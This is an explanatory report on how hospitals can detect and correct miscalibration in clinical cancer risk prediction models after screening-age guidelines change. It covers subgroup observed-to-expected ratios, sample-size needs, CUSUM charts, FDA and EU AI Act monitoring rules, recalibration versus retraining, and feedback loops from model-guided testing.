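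### A total that hides the error

Suppose that a health system cares for the invented cohort, in which doctors found 49 cancers instead of the expected 30, and for 400,000 older people. For the older group, the model expects 600 cancers and doctors find 600. Overall O/E is

(49 + 600) / (30 + 600) = 649 / 630 ≈ 1.03

Most people would call that excellent calibration. A statistical test on the total would not trigger an alarm either, because chance alone would produce 649 or more cases in nearly a quarter of years.

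Splitting results by age helps only if the age bands match the ages the guideline change affects. If 49 cancers are found at ages 45 to 49 and the model expected 30, the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is 1.6. If the health system instead reports ages 40 to 49 together, and the younger half has 15 cancers expected and 15 found, O/E for the band is 64/45, or 1.4. A single band for everyone under 65 could hide the excess almost entirely.

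Hospitals do not always check how a model performs within subgroups of patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed surgical risk models for ten years after their training data ended. It monitored and updated them for the patient population as a whole, to match what it describes as current practice.

Calculating O/E separately for flagged and unflagged people also shows where the model underpredicts. Among the 1,000 people it flags, the model predicts 20 diagnoses and 20 occur, so O/E is 1.0. Among the other 99,000, it predicts 10 and doctors find 29, so O/E is 2.9. The calibration slope captures this pattern in one number. It measures how much the observed log-odds of a diagnosis rise when the predicted log-odds rise by one, and it should be 1. Here it falls to about 0.8 because all the additional cases are among people with low scores. If every patient's odds of a diagnosis had risen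 by the same factor, the slope would have stayed at 1.

### How many cases a clinic needs

Narrow age bands contain few cases, so a single year's count can be well above the prediction by chance. A clinic with 20,000 patients aged 45 to 49 has a fifth as many as the invented cohort, so its model predicts 6 cancers a year, and doctors will find about 10 after the guideline change. Without the change, they would still find 10 or more in about 8% of years. Over two years, the model predicts 12 cancers, and the probability of finding 20 or more without the change is about 2%.

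These calculations treat the number of cases as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare events that occur independently. They also assume that the clinic finds the average number of cases, which it might not. If the clinic investigates whenever it finds 11 or more cases in a year, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of years. The clinic would reach 11 cases in the first year after the change only about 39% of the time.

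The actual rise in the United States was also more gradual than in the invented example. At 12% a year, a clinic that used to find 6 cases a year would find about 23 over the next three years instead of 18. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the clinic would find 23 or more about 14% of the time by chance, so three years of data would still leave it unsure whether the rate had risen.

A standard approximation gives the number of expected cases E that a clinic needs to detect a true ratio R, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing:

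E ≈ [1.24 / (√R − 1)]²

| True O/E | Expected cases needed | One clinic (6 a year) | Five clinics together (30 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 170 | 28 years | Nearly 6 years |
| 1.4 | 46 | Nearly 8 years | 18 months |
| 1.6 | 22 | Nearly 4 years | 9 months |

A single clinic could easily replace its model before it had enough cases to find the error. The subgroup search of Ji and colleagues has the same limit because it requires at least 25 cases a year.

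### Control charts and their false alarms

Factories have long used control charts to decide whether a process has changed or is only fluctuating. The simplest kind plots a number such as O/E each month and signals when it crosses a limit, which works for sudden large errors. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations, so it suits a moderate error that persists.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) argues that researchers have studied calibration thoroughly but have few methods for monitoring it as predictions come in. It proposes a CUSUM for this purpose and tests it in simulations and on an image classifier, so its performance on cancer records is unknown. For counts of cases, a common version of the chart works as follows. In month t, a hospital takes the observed cases O and the expected cases E and updates a running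 sum C:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + O_t × ln R − E_t × (R − 1))

R is the ratio the hospital wants to detect. With R set to 1.6, each recorded case adds 0.47 to the sum and each expected case subtracts 0.60. When the model is right, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the sum stays near zero. The sum can't fall below zero, so several years without excess cases don't delay a later alarm. A second chart with R below 1 can watch for the opposite error, such as too few prostate diagnoses after advice against testing.

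Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 4. The five clinics together expect 2.5 cases a month and find 4.1, so the sum grows by about 0.42 a month. If cases arrived at exactly that rate, the chart would signal after nearly ten months. A chart for one clinic would take about four years. A limit of 2 would halve both delays but cause more false alarms.

A hospital that charts five age bands for each of ten models has 50 charts. If each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, staff would have to investigate about 30 false alarms a year and might soon stop taking alarms seriously. It seems better to reserve the most sensitive charts for age bands that a new guideline affects and to set wider limits for the others.

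An alarm can also reflect a real change in the data that has nothing to do with screening, and a chart cannot show whether the cause was a new diagnosis code or a new screening age. When the United States moved to a new system of diagnosis codes, one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% at once, according to a study of 18 million adults cited by Finlayson and colleagues.

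*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a more flexible method that updates a calibration curve with each new outcome and adjusts the length of the period it examines. The method signals when calibration error crosses a threshold and identifies which recent data are stable enough for recalibration. *Validation is not enough* recommends tracking the calibration slope or intercept over a moving window rather than relying on AUC or the number of alerts. Both methods seem sensible for a change in screening age if the hospital applies them to each age band. They still depend on recorded cases, so they can't avoid the delays in the table above.

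### Ask the people who know about the change

The non-statistical advice in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* may be more valuable than any statistical chart. It recommends that a hospital set up a committee of clinical and technical members who keep in touch with departments and senior managers, so that they hear about major changes in practice. The committee should recheck the model when the clinical criteria for a predicted condition change meaningfully. The letter discusses disease definitions, such as competing criteria for sepsis, but a new screening age calls for the same response.

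The committee should also track how often doctors make each diagnosis, along with the model's accuracy and calibration, and ask clinical and administrative staff about upcoming changes in coding. In one example from the supplement, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled almost immediately after new sepsis codes and payment categories took effect. Severe cases rose 2.8-fold, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Wider screening also adds milder cases to the records, and in both situations a model trained before the change would predict too few diagnoses.

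The letter also asks doctors and nurses to report a model whose predictions differ from their own judgment, and asks the committee to reply to each report so that they know someone has read it. This worked for sepsis alerts. It is less likely to work here, because a doctor would also consider a 47-year-old without symptoms to be at low risk. Doctors can help more by reporting that they have started to offer the test at 45.

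### What the rules require in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer would normally need FDA's agreement before making an important change to such a device, which could delay the repair of an outdated model. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way to avoid this delay. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they should have. FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application.

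A manufacturer could presumably use such a plan to cover recalibration after a change in screening age. But the plan is optional, and it allows updates without requiring anyone to check whether one is needed.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA listed changes to clinical guidelines among the factors that may affect how an AI device behaves in practice, and asked what should prompt a more intensive evaluation. It also acknowledged that many devices undergo mainly retrospective tests, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave when conditions change. The request, which was open for comments until 1 December 2025, was for discussion only and created no duties.

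The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Manufacturers that already have a monitoring plan under other EU product law can add these requirements to it. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The monitoring duty would seem to cover a loss of accuracy caused by a change in screening guidelines, although the article does not mention guidelines.

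Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions, so a provider could make a check compulsory by writing it into them. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for a model that predicts cancer over two years, because nobody could compare the old scores with the eventual diagnoses.

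None of this applies to AI in medical devices yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit these duties where they overlap with laws on particular products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

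The Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals regularly test their AI tools and check those that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. It advises hospitals to specify in the purchase contract who will do the monitoring. It also recommends close contact with vendors, so that hospitals hear about model updates that might require an unplanned check. A new screening guideline changes patients' care but not the software, so a vendor would have no update to announce.

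The Joint Commission followed this with a certification in June 2026, which is voluntary (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Its standards include monitoring, but the certification assesses the hospital's procedures and does not validate individual AI tools (Healthcare Innovation: *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The first health system earned it in August 2026.

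At present, a hospital that kept using its colorectal model unchecked after a guideline change would probably break none of these rules. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect declining performance, and that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

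### A review that starts with the guideline

A hospital can still choose to start a review when a new guideline, or even a draft, comes out. The ACS's prostate screening recommendations of 12 November 2026 are a current example. Few men will have been tested because of them yet, so hospitals still have time to record normal practice from before the change.

The hospital should first list every model that predicts prostate cancer or uses PSA as an input, and the groups whose testing should change. The groups follow the guideline's risk categories, so men who should now start testing at 45 need a separate group from those who start at 50. For each group, the hospital should save the past year's PSA tests, expected cancers and recorded cancers. It should do the same for a group or a test that the guideline does not affect, as the New York researchers did with cholesterol tests.

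The hospital also has to keep each patient's score, with its date and the model version that produced it. If the vendor updates the model midyear and nobody records the change, the expected number will combine scores from both versions, and an error in the old version may disappear from the chart before anyone understands it.

From then on, someone should record how doctors found each cancer, ideally at diagnosis. Three options may be enough: a routine screening test, symptoms, or another reason, such as a scan for something else. In the colorectal example, these records would show that the whole excess came from screening. Prostate cancers will be harder to classify, because a doctor may order a PSA test for a man whose urinary symptoms come from a harmless enlargement of the prostate.

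Most hospitals will need to pool their data. The five clinics in the table would only have to share observed and expected counts for each band, month and model version, so patient records could stay at each clinic. They should also report each clinic's results separately, because a clinic that mails test kits to everyone may have a large error while another has none. Pooling those two would make the first clinic's error look half as large as it is.

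The review date should depend on the number of expected cases rather than on a fixed interval. A network that expects 30 cases a year in the affected band could check test orders every quarter and review calibration after about nine months to detect an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 1.6, or after 18 months to detect 1.4. If orders have hardly changed by then, a normal O/E means only that few people have been screened, and the committee should set another date.

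A second review is necessary even if the first finds a clear error. In the earlier example of a backlog, the number of recorded cases had returned to normal by the third year of screening, so a correction based on the first year would by then have been 40% too high. Until the committee has decided how to update the model, doctors should not use a low score as a reason to withhold screening from anyone in the new age band.

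## Updating the model after a guideline change

Once a hospital knows that its model underestimates risk at ages 45 to 49, it can adjust the predictions, fit a new model or choose a different outcome to predict. Hospitals rarely do any of these. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that only 13% had been updated after their introduction. It lists no updates for the two colorectal cancer models or the one lung cancer model it covered.

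### Shifting the predictions

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities that come out of a model and leaves the model's own weights alone. In the standard version, which Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) describe in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, the hospital turns each old probability p into a new probability q:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

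Logistic recalibration multiplies the old model's log-odds by a slope b and adds an intercept a. Both are estimated from recent patients whose outcomes are known. If b is fixed at 1, only the intercept changes, and everyone's odds of a diagnosis rise or fall by the same factor. For a rare disease, the risk changes by almost the same factor as the odds.

In the health system described earlier, doctors found 649 cancers, 1.03 times the expected number. Shifting the intercept for all patients gives a = 0.03, which raises every predicted risk by about 3%. This barely helps at ages 45 to 49, where the predicted number rises from 30 to 31 but doctors found 49. It also makes predictions slightly worse for older people, for whom the model was right, because it now predicts 618 cancers and doctors found 600.

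A separate intercept for ages 45 to 49, with a = 0.50, raises the expected number of cases in that band to 49, but it makes some previously correct predictions wrong. The table gives O/E after each correction, and the last two columns split the younger band into the 1,000 people the model flags and the other 99,000.

| Correction | Older people | All aged 45 to 49 | Flagged, 45 to 49 | Unflagged, 45 to 49 |
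|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| One intercept for everyone | 0.97 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 2.8 |
| Separate intercept for 45 to 49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Separate intercept and slope for 45 to 49 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Because the separate intercept applies the same correction to people with and without symptoms, the model predicts about 33 cancers in the flagged group, where doctors found 20. Estimating the slope as well (b = 0.8, a = −0.8) solves this. The fit is perfect only because the example has two levels of risk and the correction has two adjustable numbers. Real scores vary continuously, so some error would remain.

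None of these corrections changes the order of people within the band, so the model still flags the same 1,000 people, its sensitivity stays at 41%, and the 19 newly detected cases still rank near the bottom. A separate intercept can move some 47-year-olds ahead of some 55-year-olds, which matters if a clinic ranks all ages together, but it cannot move a 47-year-old with a hidden tumour ahead of a healthier 47-year-old with a higher score.

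Recalibration can send the wrong people for tests. Mishra and colleagues prove that if a clinic acts on a fixed risk threshold, the most useful recalibrated version of a model is the one whose predictions are accurate at that threshold. Their example is a heart disease guideline that recommends statins above a 10-year risk of 7.5%, which implies that the drug's benefit to a person who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times its harm to a person who would not. Suppose a clinic investigates 47-year-olds whose cancer risk exceeds 2%. Predictions around 2% were accurate before the separate intercept was added. Afterwards, a person with bleeding whose real risk is 1.3% gets a prediction of 2.1% and an unnecessary referral, while nearly everyone with a hidden tumour stays far below the threshold. Mishra and colleagues propose giving patients near the threshold more weight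 when estimating a and b. This makes the estimates less precise, because the other patients count for less.

Checking calibration by age group is worthwhile even when a model looks well calibrated overall. In the English test of BLOODTRACC, Virdee and colleagues found calibration slopes of 0.92 for men and 0.95 for women, close to the ideal of 1, but the models still underestimated risk in people aged 70 and over.

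### What 15 studies found by 2021, and what later ones add

In 2021, Guo and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, all early attempts to keep clinical models accurate as practice changed. Twelve refitted the model and seven recalibrated its predictions. Every form of recalibration improved calibration, but often left the ranking of patients no better. Refitting also improved calibration, though often by no more than recalibration did. Refitting preserved the ranking in one case, where a hospital had changed its record-keeping system and researchers refitted the model each year on the previous year's data. The best method depended on how much new data there was, how complex the model was and what had changed. Only one study concerned cancer testing, in men who had a prostate biopsy.

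Newer comparisons show that the results of updating a model depend heavily on the number of new cases. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from 14 survey answers given by American students in 2015 and applied it to four later surveys. The score ranked students by risk about equally well throughout, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.86, but overestimated risk in three of the four surveys. The researchers then updated it with samples of different sizes. With 250 students, of whom only 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, refitting all the weights lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and shifting the intercept gave better results than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 students and about 100 attempts, shifting the intercept was still better almost every time.

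The hypothetical cohort, with 49 cancers a year, would take about two years to collect 100 cases. Even an estimate of the intercept alone would be uncertain before then. After one year, with 49 cases found and 30 expected, the 95% confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) would run from 1.2 to 2.2. A clinic a fifth of that size, with 10 cases found and 6 expected, would have an interval from 0.8 to 3.1, so the clinic could not tell whether to raise or lower its predictions.

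But updating the intercept was enough in the suicide study because the score still ranked students as well as before. After a guideline lowers the screening age, the model's ranking gets worse too. *Learning from drops*, on the use of AI with blood samples in cancer research, recommends cautious recalibration if the ranking is intact and new weights if the links between features and outcome have changed substantially. By that rule, the screening model needs new weights, but there are very few cases from which to estimate them. There is some evidence that refitting can still be worth trying. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, cite a study in which a formal test for choosing between updates sometimes selected new weights over a new intercept even in small samples.

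Frequent retraining works well when outcomes are common and known quickly. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of use at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. By 2024, a model that was never retrained was off by an average of 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for a model retrained weekly. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day and knew each outcome almost at once. But the five clinics in the earlier monitoring example would expect only 30 cancers a year at ages 45 to 49, so monthly retraining would mostly fit their model to noise.

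### Old weights and a recent baseline

Temporal recalibration is a compromise between shifting the intercept and refitting. Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023), in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*, developed it for predicting survival after a cancer diagnosis. A model that predicts 10-year survival needs patients diagnosed at least 10 years ago, but treatment has improved since then, so the model tends to overestimate a new patient's risk of death. Their method has two steps:

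1. Estimate the effect of each feature, such as age or tumour stage, from all the years of data.
2. Keep those effects fixed, and re-estimate the baseline risk from a recent window only.

Researchers tested temporal recalibration on 4,683 Americans diagnosed with colon cancer from 1995 to 2004, using a window covering the last three years. For patients diagnosed in 2005, the ordinary model overestimated the 10-year risk of death from colon cancer, and temporal recalibration brought the predictions closer to what happened. Also estimating the predictors' effects from the recent window helped, but the researchers warn that this can overfit when there are few cases.

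After a change in screening age, temporal recalibration needs few new cases because the old records still supply most of the information. The developer would have to give ages 45 to 49 their own baseline, since a common one would again spread the correction over everyone. The larger problem is that screening changes how strongly symptoms predict a recorded tumour, but the method keeps their old weights. In the earlier example, doctors were nine times as likely to record a tumour in a person with rectal bleeding as in a person without symptoms. Once 30% of people go for screening, that ratio falls to 2.7, so the weight for bleeding should shrink by a lot. Booth and colleagues also note that the method leaves the ranking of patients unchanged in a model of a single outcome.

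### Retraining on recent years

Of these updates, only retraining can lower the weight for bleeding, move the jump in risk from age 50 to 45, and perhaps find features that distinguish people with symptomless tumours. It is therefore the only one that could move the 19 new cases up the ranking. How far they would move depends on whether the records contain any sign of the tumours.

A developer who retrains a model must choose how many years of data to use. A sliding window drops the oldest year when a new one is added. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window, the model will be calibrated to the middle of the window instead of the end. At the 12% annual growth that US registries recorded at ages 45 to 49, the rate at the end would be a third higher than in the middle, so the model would predict about 25% too few cases from its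 first day of use. A shorter window is more up to date but contains fewer cases. Developers can instead keep all the data and give older records less weight, but Jenkins and colleagues say that researchers have not settled how quickly to discount them.

A short window has another drawback after a guideline change, because the first round of screening is unusual. The next table compares the yearly totals from the backlog example with three forecasts: the old model's constant 30, the previous year's total, and the average of the previous three years.

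| Year | Recorded cases | Old model | One-year window | Three-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 30 | 42 | 34 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 7 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 24 |

Over the eight years, the old model's errors total 36 cases, and each window's total 48, because both windows adjust to the backlog just as it disappears. The example favours the old model because screening stops after five years. In the United States, where screening will continue, a model that isn't updated would probably keep predicting too few cases. Still, a developer who retrains on 2022 alone will probably have to retrain again.

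*When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a way to decide how much new data to collect before retraining a model. In its tests on forecasting problems, retraining on a suitable amount of data did at least as well as continual small updates, which often could not keep up with a sudden change. The tests did not include medical problems. Data from a first round of screening could also be plentiful and still predict later rounds poorly.

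A hospital can also use its monitoring results to decide when to update the model and by how much. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* cites a study of kidney injury after heart catheterisation in which a model updated this way was retrained once and recalibrated twice in six years. That model was better calibrated than the original or one retrained every year.

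Such a system needs to monitor the right group, though. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, the ten-year study of surgical models, monitoring the whole population prompted two recalibrations of the model for deaths, four for pneumonia and six for readmissions. These updates narrowed some differences in performance by race and sex and widened others. A correction prompted by an overall O/E could do the same to differences between age groups. There is also little experience of automatic retraining in live use, and according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, the evidence for it comes largely from old records, simulations and synthetic data.

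### Find the cause before correcting

All of these methods start from a gap between predictions and outcomes, and a hospital could apply any of them without asking what caused the gap. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hospital should find the cause first. It gives the hypothetical example of a cancer recurrence model built at Hospital A that predicts poorly at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tissue differently. Suppose Hospital B recalibrates the model. If its pathologists are the unusual ones, most other hospitals should keep using the original. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's way of assessing tissue, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong even for Hospital B's own patients.

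Knowing the cause of an error can also save other hospitals from having to rediscover it. In one real example, researchers built a model for indolent (slow-growing) prostate cancer using patients at a clinic, and it underestimated the share of indolent cancers among men in a screening setting. Men usually come to a clinic for a reason, and their disease tends to be more aggressive, so anyone who uses such a model in a screening programme should expect the same error.

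Hospitals often can't find the cause, and Mishra and colleagues think recalibration may then be prudent because patients need usable predictions in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that time and data are limited, but say that even a partial explanation helps. They oppose recalibration only when it is done automatically.

Their advice is easier to apply when the change is a new screening age, because the hospital knows the date of the change and the ages affected. If it has also recorded how doctors found each cancer, it can confirm that screening produced the excess. The hospital can then rule out a single correction for everyone, but choosing the right correction for ages 45 to 49 also requires knowing what would have happened to the extra cases without screening.

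| The extra cases are | To forecast diagnoses | To estimate who has an undetected cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers that would have caused symptoms later | Raise the predictions for as long as screening continues | Raise them for unscreened people, whose hidden tumours the old labels left out |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | Raise them, because these patients also need appointments and treatment | Do not raise them, because finding these cancers does the patient no good |
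| A backlog from the first round | Raise them for a few years, then lower them | Raise them for people not yet screened and lower them after a clear test |

The first and last rows overlap because a backlog consists mostly of real early cancers, but they differ in how long the excess lasts. As with Hospital B's planned switch to new methods, a correction based on today's records stays accurate for only a limited time.

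The last row also suggests that adding the date, type and result of each person's last screening test to the features would work better than any intercept correction. After one round of screening in the invented cohort, the 70,000 unscreened people still have 49 of the hidden cancers, or 7 per 10,000, while the 30,000 screened people have about 2, or fewer than 1 per 10,000. A correction for the whole band averages the two groups and is wrong for both. With the added features, the model can tell the groups apart, and its predictions will fall without further correction as more people are screened.

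The extra cases are probably a mixture of overdiagnosed cancers and cancers worth finding. If 5 of the 19 were overdiagnosed, there would be 44 cancers worth finding instead of 49, and the factor for the band would be about 1.5 instead of 1.6. That difference is well within the statistical uncertainty of a single year, and it matters less than how long the excess lasts.

### Choosing what to predict

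The table also shows that one set of predictions cannot serve every purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many surgeons and colonoscopy appointments it will need should predict any recorded diagnosis, since an overdiagnosed cancer takes up as much operating time as a dangerous one. Here it even helps if the model learns who tends to go for screening, so insurance status and past attendance are legitimate features. Recent data also matter more than a stable definition of disease.

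Most existing models predict diagnosed cancer, largely because the records contain diagnoses. Virdee and colleagues had 24,517 diagnoses in BLOODTRACC's English data, although only 0.3% to 0.4% of patients were diagnosed. But a clinic that uses such a model to choose whom to test will favour people who would have been tested anyway.

For that decision, the clinic would ideally predict which people have an undetected cancer or dangerous polyp. A developer can get close by training only on people who have had a screening colonoscopy. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that one such model, described earlier, had an AUC of 0.98 when its developers counted advanced adenomas (the polyps most likely to become cancer) along with cancers. Counting adenomas also provides many more cases, and removing these polyps can prevent cancer. But people who agree to a colonoscopy may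 differ from those who don't, and the clinic needs predictions mainly for the second group. The prevalence constraint used in the breast cancer study could help, but only if the prevalence figure includes undetected tumours.

Advanced cancer is a reasonable target if the aim is to find people whom screening fails to reach. In the earlier insurance example, a model trained on all diagnoses favoured insured people, although the uninsured had more undetected cancers. More of the cancers among the uninsured will presumably be advanced by the time doctors find them, so a model trained on advanced cancers should favour the uninsured instead. Very few overdiagnosed cancers would affect this model, but it would have few cases to learn from. If a quarter of the 30 symptom-detected cancers in the invented cohort were advanced, there would be 7 or 8 a year among 100,000 people. Some of these would be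 fast-growing tumours that a routine test might have missed.

Deaths matter most to patients, and a panel weighing the benefits of screening against its harms has good reason to predict them. Predicting deaths works poorly for a hospital that needs to update its model soon, because the results take a long time to arrive. Temporal recalibration would suit a model of deaths better than one of diagnoses, because Booth and colleagues designed it for changes like a steady improvement in survival.

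### When the model decides who gets tested

Retraining relies on the new records to show which patients have cancer. If a clinic uses the model to choose whom to screen, those records partly reflect the model's earlier predictions, because cancers are less likely to be found in patients who weren't screened.

Suppose 100,000 people fall into two equal groups with the same amount of cancer. In each group, symptoms lead to 15 diagnoses a year and another 35 cancers stay hidden. By chance, the old model gives group A slightly higher scores, so the clinic offers screening only to group A. Of those invited, 60% accept, and the test finds 90% of their tumours. Screening finds about 19 of group A's hidden cancers and leaves 16, while all 35 in group B stay hidden. The records now contain 34 cancers in group A and 15 in group B. A model retrained on these records will estimate that group A has more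 than twice the risk, which seems to justify continuing to screen group A.

Chang and colleagues described this loop for undertested patients. A hospital that updates its model conscientiously can make it worse, because each update strengthens the false difference. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the retrained model predicts 34 and 15 diagnoses, and if the clinic keeps testing in the same way, the records will roughly match those predictions until the backlog in group A runs out.

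Recalibration can create a similar loop. *Naive Calibration*, a theoretical economics paper, models a person who corrects their estimates by comparing past ones with what happened, without noticing that earlier decisions determined which outcomes entered the data. The person becomes too pessimistic, and feedback makes this worse. A clinic could make the same mistake if it checked its model only on the people it had tested. Some of them would have scored too high by chance, so tests would find fewer cancers than predicted. If the clinic then lowered everyone's predicted risk, some people who needed a test would fall below the threshold.

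Successful prevention also distorts the labels. When doctors remove polyps before they turn into cancer, the patients' records show no cancer, so a model retrained on those records would associate the features behind their high scores with low risk. Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier warning that using a model can change the data and so affect the model's later performance.

In a simulation that Guo and colleagues cite, a model's false positives influenced later labels, and models refitted on all available data were less affected than models refitted on recent data alone. But the oldest records predate the guideline change. A developer who goes back to 2017 to avoid the model's influence gets labels from a time when almost no 47-year-olds had been screened.

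The more reliable protection is to keep testing some people whatever their score. A small random sample would find too few cancers. Among the 99,000 unflagged people in the invented cohort, 70 have a hidden tumour, so 1,000 random tests would find fewer than one on average, and finding 20 would take more than 30,000 tests. Advanced adenomas are more common, so random testing would find enough of them sooner. Offering screening to everyone from 45, as the guideline recommends, provides tests on that scale as part of ordinary care. A hospital that does this can use the model to decide who gets an extra reminder, record who received one, and retrain the model mainly on people who came for screening because of their age.
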